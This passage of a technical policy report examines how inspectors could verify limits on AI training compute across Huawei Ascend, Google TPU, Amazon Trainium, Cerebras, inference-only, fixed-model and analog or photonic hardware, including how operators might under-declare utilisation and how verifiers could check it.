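If an agreement required RepOps and the slowdown stayed the same, a cluster of 100,000 chips would do the work of 20,000. Few operators would accept that. It would be far cheaper for the verification centre to own some of the same chips. Cankaya found that A100s rented from two cloud companies gave identical results. If Ascend chips of the same type also give identical results, a few reference machines could check a very large cluster.

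One CloudMatrix384, Huawei's machine with 384 Ascend 910Cs, would be enough for many checks. At 30% of its rated 16-bit speed, it could do the arithmetic for the sample of 3,200 answers in less than a minute. Training steps take longer. If an operator divided a run of 10²⁶ operations into 100,000 equal steps, each step would require 10²¹ operations. The machine would need

10²¹ ÷ (384 × 7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 11,000 seconds,

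or about three hours, to repeat one. A single 910C would take about seven weeks.

The centre would need separate reference machines for each type of Ascend and others for Cambricon's chips, along with the operator's exact software. The operator's data has to stay in a sealed facility anyway, so China could host the machines. Inspectors could pick them at random from the operator's own stock. American inspectors might still distrust an Ascend's results. They could repeat some of the work on Nvidia GPUs as a rough check for large errors, and use the Ascends for exact comparisons.

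A finished software model would let the verifier work without Huawei's Ascend chips, but engineers would need real Ascends to build and test the model. Either way, an American verifier would have to get some Ascends before the agreement took effect.

### Compute accounting

To look for undeclared work, the verifier has to calculate how much the chips could have done:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

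Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves on useful work. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Take 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the rated 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they could do at most

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ = 7.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

The chips would do 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations at 30% utilisation and 3.5 × 10²⁶ at 45%. An operator that declared 30% but achieved 45% could hide about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than a hundred times the limit of 10²⁴ in one draft treaty.

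The verifier would have to know the cluster's utilisation to within 0.13 percentage points to rule out a single hidden run of 10²⁴ operations, but only to within 13 points to rule out one of 10²⁶ operations.

Honest utilisation varies by much more than 13 points, even on familiar chips. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same model design on one server with eight H100s and got 40.5% utilisation with standard software, 5.9% with RepOps using 8-bit integers and 3.3% with RepOps using 16-bit numbers. When they spread the work over six servers with a slow network, utilisation with the standard software fell to 26.6%.

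Immature software makes low declared utilisation easier to believe for an Ascend chip. An operator might declare 10% and blame Huawei's software. If the true figure were 30%, the operator could hide almost 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the 90-day example. Estimates also go out of date as the software improves. If an update raised utilisation from 30% to 36%, an operator that kept declaring 30% would hide 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

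Clusters that serve users have even more spare capacity, because writing an answer token by token typically uses a third to a fifth as much of a chip's arithmetic capacity as reading a prompt. An operator might use that spare capacity for undeclared work.

### Measuring what an unfamiliar chip can do

The verifier can narrow the uncertainty by running the declared code on its own Ascends and timing it. If a training step takes 20 seconds on the verifier's machine but the operator says it took 30, the operator has to explain what its cluster did for the other third of the time. If such tests established utilisation to within one percentage point, the most an operator could hide in the 90-day example would fall to 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations. That is too little for a training run of 10²⁶ operations but enough for seven runs of 10²⁴.

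Tests on a small reference machine may overestimate what a large cluster achieves, as the drop from 40.5% to 26.6% with only six servers suggests. Inspectors could avoid this by timing the job on the operator's full cluster for a few hours under supervision. They would also need to check the chips' peak speed, in case the designer understated it.

The operator could also declare deliberately slow code, then secretly run a faster version and use the time saved for other work. The verifier's test would confirm that the declared code was slow, and an exact comparison would expose the faster version only if it rounded differently. The verifier would therefore need engineers who know Ascend chips well enough to judge how fast the job could run, and many of the people who do probably work for Huawei or its customers.

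## What do chips designed by AI and cloud companies change?

Inspectors could count most custom chips at the same factories that make Nvidia's, but they would have less reason to trust the chips' reports. The company under inspection may design the chip, write its firmware and hold the keys that sign those reports. Each company also connects its chips in its own way, so a network tap built for one cluster may not work on another.

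### The chips in use

Google's TPUs are the most common custom chips. Customers can already rent Ironwood, the seventh generation, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon". The 8t is for training, the 8i and the larger 8i Max are mainly for running models, and the 8tx is for confidential work. According to *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, by Google's chief technologist (Vahdat, 2026), TPUs have nearly 100 customers, and some now install the chips in their own data centres. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that Oracle also plans to offer TPUs on its cloud.

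Amazon's current chip is Trainium3. Its successor, Trainium4, should enter production systems in the second half of 2027, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on the October earnings call that Amazon installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds. That is roughly 2.3 million a year, but the figure isn't limited to Trainium, and Amazon also buys a very large number of Nvidia GPUs.

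TechRadar reports that Microsoft wants its own chips to become its main AI hardware, and that its chip line has reached the Maia 300. Meta designs its MTIA chips for its own data centres, where they first helped to choose which posts and advertisements to show. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would install 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. Cerebras, a Californian company, makes each accelerator from almost a whole silicon wafer.

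| Designer | Chip | Foundry | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood, with the eighth generation to follow | TSMC | Google, its cloud customers and some outside data centres |
| Amazon | Trainium3, with Trainium4 due in late 2027 | TSMC | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Microsoft | Maia 300 | TSMC for the earlier Maia 200 | Microsoft |
| Meta | MTIA | TSMC | Meta |
| OpenAI | A first chip, developed with Broadcom | TSMC | OpenAI |
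| Cerebras | WSE-3 | TSMC | Cerebras's cloud and outside buyers |

### Counting chips that nobody sells

An inspector at TSMC would see nearly all of these chips. Google and Amazon also compete with Nvidia for the same packaging lines and HBM. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links TSMC's capacity to Amazon's decision to sell its chips. Google designs its chips with Broadcom and now MediaTek, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*, so inspectors could compare TSMC's deliveries with the partners' records and with Google's declaration.

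Counting memory would be less reliable. The MTIA chip that Meta described in 2024 used LPDDR, a type of phone memory that Huawei's 950PR probably also contains. Cerebras uses SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor itself. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) describes Trainium3SR, an SRAM-based chip that Amazon has just announced for writing answers quickly. As with the 950PR, inspectors would do better to count processor dies than memory.

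Chips that AI and cloud companies design for themselves leave fewer records after the factory than Nvidia's do. Koopmanschap and Barten list export controls, financial intelligence and the detection of illegal chip trading among the policies for keeping new chips under control. All three work best when chips change hands. Broadcom's accounts can help outsiders estimate how many TPUs Google receives, but there are no later sales records to show which data centre Google put them in or when it retired them. The verifier would need Google's internal inventory and a way to check it, such as serial numbers recorded at the packaging plant.

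This is changing as the companies look for outside customers. Jassy has said that Amazon will sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027, according to Xie and colleagues. Those sales will create invoices and, for foreign buyers, export records, but they will also spread the chips over more sites, which makes the inventory harder to check in person.

### When the designer is also the operator

When a developer trains a model on Nvidia GPUs, Nvidia signs the firmware, a separate cloud company often runs the chips, and the developer writes the training code. Faking a chip's report would normally require Nvidia's help, and Nvidia gains little from hiding one customer's violation. Google has all three roles when it trains Gemini on TPUs.

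Google could, for example, sign a special version of the TPU firmware that under-reports work and install it only in its own data centres. Customers' TPUs would run the ordinary version, so testing those would not reveal the special one. Inspectors would have to take chips at random from the halls where Google trains its models.

Google has published some of its security design. It fits its servers with Titan, a security chip of its own that checks firmware at start-up. The new 8tx goes further. AMD and Google call it the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced by hardware, according to Gibson (2026), in *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*. TechRadar describes how it works:

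1. An AMD host CPU runs the customer's job in a protected virtual machine.
2. The host checks the identity and security settings of each TPU.
3. If they are acceptable, the TPU gets direct access to the protected memory.
4. Prompts and model weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU, which isolates them while it works.

This involves a second company, because AMD's security hardware produces the attestation for the host. Google would find it harder to falsify that part of the report on its own. But the AMD processor still has to rely on the information the TPU provides about itself, and Google designs the TPU. TechRadar notes that important security details remain unpublished.

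The feature also covers little of the computing that an agreement would probably target. Google sells the 8tx for running models and small-scale training. According to its documentation, customers cannot currently attach TPUs to its ordinary confidential virtual machines. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, Google's large training system, so Google might be able to extend the protection to large training runs. This would take new engineering, because the 8t has a different host CPU and network.

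Amazon's cloud security relies on Nitro, a family of cards and chips that separate customers from the machines they rent. Matt Garman, Amazon's chief of cloud computing, presented a seventh version in December 2026 that carries up to 1.6 terabits a second. Haranas, who reported on the speech, does not mention a signed report from a Trainium chip. A Nitro card could measure or limit the traffic leaving a server, much as a guarantee processor would. However, Amazon designs both Nitro and Trainium, so a verifier would be relying on the operator's own monitor.

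### Measuring a custom chip

Compute accounting requires knowing a chip's true speed, which anyone can measure on a Trainium3 by renting one. SemiAnalysis, Xie and colleagues' firm, has tested the chip's circuits and compared its cost with that of Nvidia's GB300. A verifier could run its own tests without Amazon knowing which customer was the inspector. This method doesn't work for chips such as MTIA that only their designer uses.

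Company announcements are a poor substitute for measuring a chip's performance. In 2025 Amazon said that Trainium4 would have six times the computing performance of Trainium3. It now says ten times, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). A verifier who kept using the old number would miss 40% of each chip's capacity. Amazon disclosed this change openly, but a company that designs chips only for its own use doesn't have to announce anything.

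Comparing results exactly through re-execution would similarly require the same type of TPU and the same version of Google's XLA compiler. The compiler merges operations when it translates a developer's code into instructions for the TPU, and this can change how the chip rounds its results.

### Google's optical switches

Google joins 9,216 Ironwood chips into a pod that can work as one machine. In its published TPU designs, each rack holds 64 chips arranged as a 4×4×4 cube. Every chip has six links to its neighbours. Most of these links run through cables inside the rack, and those at the faces of the cube run over optical fibre to switches.

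Each of these switches uses tiny mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. An ordinary network switch turns the light into electrical signals and reads each packet's address before sending it on, so it can also count or copy packets. An optical switch never reads the data, and its records can show only which racks it connected.

A verifier could still put splitters on the fibres. The 64 chips have 64 × 6 = 384 link ends, and the six faces have 6 × 16 = 96, so splitters at the switches would see a quarter of the links in the pod. They would miss everything that stays inside a rack, but every exchange between racks over these links would pass them. The number of links to tap is

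(9,216 ÷ 64) × 96 ÷ 2 = 6,912.

That is fewer than one per chip, compared with 14 per chip in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. The engineering would be complicated because Google sends light in both directions along the same fibre, and both the mirrors and the splitter weaken the signal. The verifier would also need a continuous record of the mirror settings, because the rack at the other end of a fibre can change from one job to the next.

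The mirrors might be more useful for separating chips than for reading their traffic. Google already rents out pods in "slices". If inspectors could lock the mirrors, they could keep racks apart without rebuilding the machine. One Ironwood rack has about 12 terabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion parameters, but it is too slow for most forbidden training runs. Inspectors would also have to limit the ordinary data-centre network, which also connects the racks.

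The table compares groups of custom chips, assuming they run at 30% of their rated speed. The figures for Trainium4 and the 8t are for 4-bit arithmetic. Developers generally train at higher precision, so real runs on those two chips would take longer.

| Group | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood rack (64 chips, 8-bit) | 131 days | 36 years |
| Trainium3 group (144 chips, 8-bit) | 106 days | 29 years |
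| Trainium4 group (1,152 chips, 4-bit) | 1.3 days | 133 days |
| Ironwood pod (9,216 chips, 8-bit) | 22 hours | 91 days |
| TPU 8t pod (9,600 chips, 4-bit) | 8 hours | 32 days |

A verifier who watched only the traffic entering and leaving an Ironwood pod could miss an entire run of 10²⁶ operations. Amazon's groups of chips are also becoming more powerful. Trainium4 will join eight times as many chips as Trainium3 did, and each will be ten times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic.

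### Proprietary links

Inside those groups, Amazon connects chips with its own links, called NeuronLink, and Google uses at least two network designs. Google's 8t TPU keeps the older design, while the 8i has a new one called Boardfly, according to Tom's Hardware. The 8tx combines the 8t's chip with the 8i's network. Engineers might therefore need two kinds of tap for one generation of TPUs, and might need Google's help to build either.

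Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps need a redesign. A chip designer that also owns the data centre is well placed to carry it out, because it controls the board, the cables and the building. Google could put the taps into its next rack, whereas Nvidia would have to persuade its customers to accept the change.

Microsoft's Maia 200 is an easier case because it uses standard Ethernet even for the fast links between accelerators. Huawei has published the specification of its newest fabric, so outside engineers may find it easier to design a tap for some Chinese clusters than for Amazon's or Google's.

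### A chip the size of a wafer

Cerebras does not cut its wafers into separate dies. Its WSE-3 has about 900,000 small processing cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, and traffic between the cores never reaches a cable. Cerebras puts the combined speed of the links on the wafer at 214 petabits a second. The system's Ethernet ports carry about 1.2 terabits a second, so the wafer's internal links are roughly

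214 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 180,000 times as fast.

A tap on the ports would miss almost all of the communication that it would pick up in a GPU cluster, but it would still pick up the training of large models. Training needs roughly 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, to hold the weights, the planned changes and a running record of earlier changes. The wafer's 44 gigabytes are enough for a model of about 2.75 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model. For larger models, Cerebras stores the weights in a separate memory unit, streams them through the ports to the wafer layer by layer, and sends the changes back through the ports.

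A bandwidth limit should therefore work well on Cerebras systems. Training streams all of a model's weights at every step. For a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, streaming the weights once takes 13 seconds at full speed, and would take almost four hours if inspectors cut the bandwidth a thousandfold. To run a finished model, an operator can leave the weights in place across several dozen wafers, which then exchange much smaller intermediate results.

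Wafer-sized chips are also easy to count at the foundry. Each wafer yields at most one accelerator, and the design routes data around faulty cores, so inspectors avoid the uncertainty over how many dies work, which affects estimates of Huawei's output. Inspectors could not count these chips by tracking HBM deliveries or advanced packaging, because the WSE-3 uses no HBM and needs no packaging step to join separate dies.

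### Chips meant only for running models

Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips, which can run a model but not train one, among the mechanisms that governments should start developing early. Their plan for checking a limit on training is to locate the computing, exclude sites that can't do a large training run, and monitor the rest. Inspectors could exclude a data centre if all its chips were inference-only, and spend their time elsewhere.

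A designer could make a chip difficult to use for training. Training needs several times as much memory per parameter as running a model, more precise arithmetic, and fast links to combine the changes calculated by different chips. A chip without the extra memory, the extra precision, or the fast links could still run models efficiently for users.

Chips now sold for inference do not have such limits. Google also markets the 8i for reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model produces many answers and learns from their scores. Its confidential inference system, the 8tx, is "also great for small-scale training". These chips are better at inference, but nothing in them prevents training. An agreement that exempted chips marketed for inference would therefore exempt a lot of training capacity.

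Even a deliberately restricted chip might not stop a capable state from training models. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying matrices. Software can combine several low-precision operations to get a more precise result, and it can estimate how to improve a model by changing the weights slightly and running the model again. Both methods require extra computation. If they made training ten times less efficient, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need chips with the capacity of about 220,000 H100s, which is only 11% of the TPU capacity that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026.

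Scher and Thiergart also see a problem with excluding sites, because distributed training can combine small ones. They think inspectors may have to monitor even data centres of about 5,000 chips when they suspect a state of cheating.

Limiting chips to inference would also be the wrong restriction if the agreement covered the use of models. Scher and Thiergart expect that countries may eventually need to regulate inference or the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, an operator could generate the model's answers on inference-only chips and use a small number of ordinary accelerators to update the model. An agreement might also limit how many copies of a dangerous model a country runs, and inference-only chips would be well suited to running more copies than allowed.

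### Models fixed in silicon

The most restricted design has a model's weights built into its circuits. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, announced a chip of this kind in early 2026 for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The chip cannot load a different model. It can load adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust the model's behaviour, but these must be trained on other hardware.

This helps verifiers considerably because the foundry needs a pattern for the layers that contain the weights, and every chip made from that pattern runs the same model. Inspectors could compare the pattern with an approved model before production and then count the chips, without having to ask the operator which model was running.

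A fixed-model chip would also make some violations harder to reverse. Scher and Thiergart suggest controlling a deployed model by using strong security to keep its weights inside a closely monitored data centre. Anyone who removes a fixed-model chip takes the weights too. If testers later found the model dangerous, no software update could erase it, so inspectors would have to collect the chips.

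Taalas's chip doesn't use HBM or advanced packaging, and TSMC makes it with an older process than leading accelerators use. More factories could make such chips, so factory tracking would have to cover more of them. For now the approach suits small models. A model with a trillion parameters has 125 times as many weights as Llama 3.1 8B, and its owner would need to spread them over many chips, which would all become obsolete when a better model appears.

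### Domestic regulators and foreign verifiers

Congress could require Google and Amazon, but not Huawei, to publish their security designs, build in network taps or admit inspectors. The pending Chip Security Act, which covers only exports, would not require any of this. Baker and colleagues also suggest pilot programmes based on voluntary commitments by companies, which could begin without a new law.

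A company would find it hard to deceive its own government about custom chips for long. It would have to keep its chip designers and data-centre staff quiet and make its declaration match Broadcom's and TSMC's records. Investigators could question employees under oath, and whistleblowers would have legal protection. A domestic regulator might therefore accept signed reports from a TPU if it could also inspect the firmware and take some chips for testing.

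China could not rely on any of this. Washington could order Google, Broadcom and AMD to help conceal a violation, just as Beijing could order Huawei and SMIC. A signature from AMD would add little, because AMD is also subject to American law. Chinese inspectors would want to choose TPUs at random from Google's data centres and examine them under a microscope. They would probably also want a gateway at the edge of the site, which would work even if they didn't trust the TPUs.

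Verifiers would also need some TPUs of their own for re-execution. Google now lets customers install TPUs outside its data centres, so it could supply a verification centre without developing a new kind of product. But US export controls restrict sales of such fast chips to China. The US government would have to make an exception, or the two sides would have to keep these TPUs in a sealed facility in the United States.

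## Could analog, photonic or other new hardware escape the present designs?

Analog and photonic hardware could escape some of the present verification designs, especially chip counting and exact re-execution, but nobody has used it to train a large model. It calculates with electric currents or light instead of binary digits. It still needs ordinary computers to store the model, supply the data and send out the results, and inspectors could monitor those computers in the usual ways.

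### How currents and light multiply numbers

AI chips mostly multiply a list of inputs by a table of weights, called a matrix. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 2, and the matrix produces two outputs:

- first output: 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8
- second output: 1 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 9

A digital chip fetches the four weights from memory, multiplies four times and adds twice.

An analog in-memory chip never moves the weights. It stores each one as the conductance of a memory cell, which is how easily the cell lets current through. The cells sit in a grid, and the chip represents the inputs as 0.3 and 0.2 volts on the rows. The current through each cell is its voltage times its conductance, and currents add up where wires meet. If the cells in the first column have conductances of 2 and 1 microsiemens, that column carries

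0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 microamps.

The second column carries 0.9 microamps. A converter reads the two currents as 8 and 9.

A photonic chip can do the same with brightness. It makes two copies of a beam with brightness 3 and two of a beam with brightness 2, then passes them through modulators that dim the light. The weights are divided by four, so the modulators for the first output let through 50% and 25%. A light detector adds what arrives, 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and the electronics multiply by four to get 8. Other photonic chips make light waves interfere instead.

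Neuromorphic chips imitate nerve cells, and many of them calculate with pulses. An input of 3 becomes three pulses and an input of 2 becomes two. Each pulse adds its weight to a running total, which again reaches 8. When the total passes a threshold, the circuit sends a pulse onward. Circuits that receive no pulses use little power. Probabilistic chips contain circuits that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable odds, and these chips find an answer by averaging many flips.

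### Why the savings are smaller than they look

Digital inputs must be converted to analog signals before they enter an analog array, and the results must be converted back. The analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) used for the second step can take more energy and chip area than the analog calculation itself. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) describe this as an "ADC wall" in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*.

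Larger arrays need fewer conversions per multiplication. An array with 128 inputs and 128 outputs does 16,384 multiplications for 256 conversions, or 64 per conversion, while an array with nine inputs and three outputs does about two per conversion. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports from modelling that optical hardware saves energy on language models mainly when the models and batches are large, and this difference helps explain why. But a larger array also adds more terms into each result, so the converter has to distinguish small differences across a wider range.

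Memory is another limit. The photonic processor from Lightmatter, a Californian company, has four arrays of 128 by 128 and can hold 65,536 weights at once. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, so the electronics would have to reload the arrays about 120,000 times for each pass through the model. Resistive memory cells, the usual choice for in-memory chips, keep their weights without reloading, but Ulmann and colleagues point out that rewriting the cells takes time and energy and gradually wears them out, so they suit a fixed model better than a changing one.

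Suppose an ordinary accelerator spends 60% of its energy on arithmetic and 40% on memory, communication and control. If analog circuits cut the energy for arithmetic tenfold and leave the rest unchanged, the new total is

0.60 ÷ 10 + 0.40 = 0.46,

so the machine is 1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2 times as efficient. Even if the arithmetic used no energy at all, the gain would be only 2.5-fold. The true share may be lower than 60%, since Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* estimates that moving data costs at least as much energy and time as computing. At 50%, the tenfold saving gives a gain of 1.8.

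Ordinary chips are improving too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, they would match a 2.2-fold gain in about 20 months.

### What the machines have done so far

Lightmatter's processor, published in *Nature* in 2025, has run the most varied AI models. It recognised images with ResNet, processed text with BERT and played Atari games, with accuracy close to that of a 32-bit digital chip and no retraining. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* adds a small text generator, NanoGPT. The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format in which a block of numbers shares one scale factor. It draws 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power, so its efficiency is

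65.5 ÷ 79.6 ≈ 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt.

An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 trillion a second per watt. By these specifications, the photonic processor is less efficient, and it would take 15 of them to match the speed of one H100.

Microsoft's analog optical computer, also described in *Nature* in 2025, is much smaller but avoids most conversions. Tiny LEDs represent the state of the network, a panel of adjustable pixels holds the weights, and light detectors add the results. Analog electronics process the signal and send it around again, about every 20 nanoseconds, until it settles. In *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues used it to classify small pictures and fit curves. It holds 256 weights at 9-bit precision, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small models in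 turn. They trained the models digitally, then ran them on the device, with a digital computer handling the first and last layers. For the 256-weight picture classifier, those layers contain 12,704 weights, so the optical machine handled about 2% of the total.

The researchers project that a larger version would perform 500 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt, more than 100 times as many as a leading GPU. That machine would have 100 million weights, about 400,000 times as many as the present one holds at once.

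*Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver from Peking University that attracted attention for a reported thousandfold speed advantage over Nvidia's H100. The device solves matrix equations, which arise in wireless communication and in some advanced training methods, but it did not run or train an AI model. It inverted 16 by 16 matrices with 24-bit precision by finding a rough answer and correcting it about ten times.

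The thousandfold figure is a projection for larger, faster circuits, and it compares the solver with one core of an H100. An H100 has up to 16,896 cores, so a solver a thousand times as fast as one core would have about 6% of the whole chip's speed. Peking University's *China's analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia GPU* (2025) mentions that the speed depends on future improvements but not that the comparison is with a single core. The projected hundredfold energy saving does not depend on the number of cores.

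Lightelligence, a photonic computing company, also builds machines for narrow problems. Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) presented its PACE chip in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*. The chip multiplies by a 64 by 64 matrix and solves optimisation problems. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that it takes five nanoseconds on one type of problem, about 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. Its inputs are single bits, which suits these problems better than language models. Taichi is a Chinese photonic chiplet cited in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its developers claim 160 trillion operations per second per watt in the title of their paper.

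The 2026 results are easier to use but still small or partial. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a photonic processor that fits in a standard rack unit and connects to PyTorch, a common AI programming tool. The processor has nine inputs and three outputs. On 17 November, the German company Q.ANT showed a photonic processor and an AMD GPU running a language model together. The photonic part replaced an attention layer, which relates the words in a text to each other, with a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies. The company's announcement, *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* (Photonics Online), gives no model size or energy measurement.

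| Hardware | Size of the analog part | Task | Precision | Energy | Trained a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter processor | Four 128 × 128 arrays | Images, text, Atari games | 16-bit shared-scale format | 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt | No, ran existing models |
| Microsoft optical computer | 256 weights | Small images, curves | 9-bit | 500 trillion per second per watt, projected | No, trained digitally |
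| Peking University solver | 8 × 8 array, plus a larger memory chip | Matrix equations | 24-bit after corrections | Up to 100 times better than digital, projected | No AI model |
| Lightelligence PACE | 64 × 64 array | Optimisation | 1-bit inputs | No comparable figure | No AI model |
| Q.ANT NPU Gen 2+ | Not disclosed | Part of a language model | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No, ran one with a GPU |

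Attention may be a good target for analog memory because an ordinary chip must fetch a growing record of earlier words for every new word. Ulmann and colleagues describe a design that keeps this record inside an analog array. It would use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU and respond up to 100 times faster, with text quality comparable to that of GPT-2, a 2019 language model.

Neuromorphic hardware has a stronger product candidate in IBM's NorthPole. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the chip as moving toward production, with up to five times the H100's energy efficiency on vision tasks. NorthPole places memory beside its computing circuits but calculates digitally, so a verifier could treat it much like a custom chip.

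### Optical links between ordinary chips

Some "photonic" products for AI carry data between ordinary accelerators and do no arithmetic. The mirror switches in Google's TPU pods already work this way. Those switches have 136 ports, while a laboratory chip from PsiQuantum has eight (Downing 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*). Lightmatter sells an optical interconnect called Passage and, in its introduction to the photonic processor, describes connecting millions of chips as today's problem.

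Optical links change where inspectors can attach a network tap, but the accelerators at each end still do digital arithmetic at a speed inspectors can measure. So a news report that a data centre has "photonic chips" is no evidence that compute accounting or re-execution would fail there.

### Could more factories make it?

Some analog hardware would weaken the assumption that only a few factories can make accelerators. The Peking University team used no HBM and a commercial 40-nanometre process, which is many generations older than SMIC's 7-nanometre line. Many factories in China can make 40-nanometre circuits, mostly for cars, appliances and industrial equipment. Inspectors would have to watch all of them or count accelerators somewhere other than the factory.

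Microsoft's design would be even harder to trace through its parts, because Kalinin and colleagues chose LEDs, light detectors and pixel panels that manufacturers already produce for consumer goods. Inspectors could not track every such component, so they would have to look for the companies that assemble the machines.

Lightmatter's processor shows that a photonic chip can also need a lot of conventional manufacturing. Dumé reports that the company used standard chipmaking methods, which many foundries have. But the processor's package contains six chips, some stacked vertically, with 50 billion transistors, compared with 80 billion in an H100. It thus uses more than half as many transistors as an H100 to deliver about 7% of the H100's 16-bit speed. A country short of advanced factories would gain little by copying it. Q.ANT's demonstration likewise depended on an AMD GPU, which inspectors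 could count in the normal way.

### What inspectors could still monitor

All these machines attach to digital computers. A Lightmatter server holds up to eight photonic processors and two Intel host CPUs, and Q.ANT's processor plugs into a standard expansion slot. At a declared site, a gateway on the outgoing cables would handle their output like that of any other chip. If the host and the analog part were permanently paired, the host could also supply the secure boot and attestation features that the analog part lacks.

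Inspectors could lose some of this access as the technology improves. Ulmann and colleagues argue that an ideal analog accelerator would keep every intermediate result in analog form and convert only the final output, to avoid the converter wall. If such a machine spread over several modules, the links between them might carry continuously varying light or voltage, so a tap would have no digital packets to hash. Inspectors could still monitor the edge of the data centre, where answers have to leave as ordinary data.

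Shavit's method of taking snapshots of a model's weights would also need changes. Ulmann and colleagues explain that analog memory cells vary from one device to the next and that their values drift over time. A developer may have to adjust the model for each device, and again later. Each device could then hold a slightly different version of the model, so no single hash would match them all. The verifier could instead hash the digital master copy on the host, but would then need evidence that the analog cells contained the same model.

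This repeated adjustment is a kind of training. An agreement that let a site only run models would need an exception for it, and an operator might use that exception to hide forbidden training. Lightmatter's processor did not need such adjustment for the models it ran, so the problem may affect resistive memory more than photonics.

### Re-running noisy work

Exact re-execution fails if the noise is large compared with the converter's steps. In the example above, the converter has to tell 0.8 microamps from 0.7 and 0.9, so any error above 0.05 changes the reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04 microamps, about one reading in five will be wrong, and a second run will produce different errors. If the standard deviation is 0.01 microamps, fewer than one reading in a million will be wrong.

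Designers of analog chips can get exact results by storing fewer levels in each memory cell. Zuo, Wang and colleagues used only eight levels and split larger numbers across several arrays. In one test, 288 low-precision multiplications produced 1,152 numbers, all exactly right. A digital chip could have done the same work with three multiplications of a 4 by 4 matrix. But AI developers may prefer to tolerate some noise, since neural networks often work well without exact arithmetic.

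For those machines, a verifier would have to compare results statistically. It could use a digital simulation like the one Microsoft's researchers built of their optical computer, which predicted the machine's answer for 99.8% of the test images. At that rate, an honest operator's machine would disagree with the simulation on about two images in 1,000. Suppose a secretly altered model disagreed on ten. If inspectors tested 1,000 images and raised an alarm at six or more disagreements, they would catch the altered model 93% of the time and accuse an honest operator less than 2% of the time. Detecting a smaller difference as reliably would require more images.

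The verifier would need an accurate simulation of the operator's own device. It would have to measure the device and remeasure it as it drifted, and the operator could try to influence those measurements. Noise may also build up in larger models. *Transcending resistive memory noise constraints for high-precision analogue computing* describes errors accumulating over the successive steps some generative models take to produce their output.

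Analog noise would also make it easier to smuggle information out. Rinberg and colleagues found that about one bit could be hidden in every 50 tokens on Nvidia chips. If the noise made five times as many tokens uncertain, the gateway would leak information five times as fast.

### How fast is an analog chip?

Compute accounting relies on operations per second, but there is no agreed way to count these for analog hardware. Q.ANT's processor performs a Fourier transform in a single optical step. For a signal with 1,024 points, a direct digital calculation takes about 1,050,000 multiplications, while the standard fast algorithm takes about 5,120. The processor's rated speed could therefore differ by a factor of about 205, depending on which digital method its owner chose for comparison.

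The Peking University team faced a similar choice and credited its solver with all the operations a digital chip would need to solve the same equation. That number grows with the cube of the matrix size. Since the circuit takes about the same time for larger matrices, the solver's rated speed rises steeply with matrix size.

Precision also complicates the comparison, because a single-bit operation in PACE does much less computation than a 16-bit operation in Lightmatter's processor. Inspectors could avoid comparing operations by measuring how fast each device completes agreed tasks, such as generating tokens with a given model at a given accuracy. That would measure useful work, but only for the tasks they tested.

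Measuring power draw could not replace measuring speed. The 2.2-fold saving would cut a 10-megawatt site's draw to 4.6 megawatts. If Microsoft's projection came true, the processors needed to match 10,000 H100s would draw about 40 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite search to detect.

### How soon could it matter?

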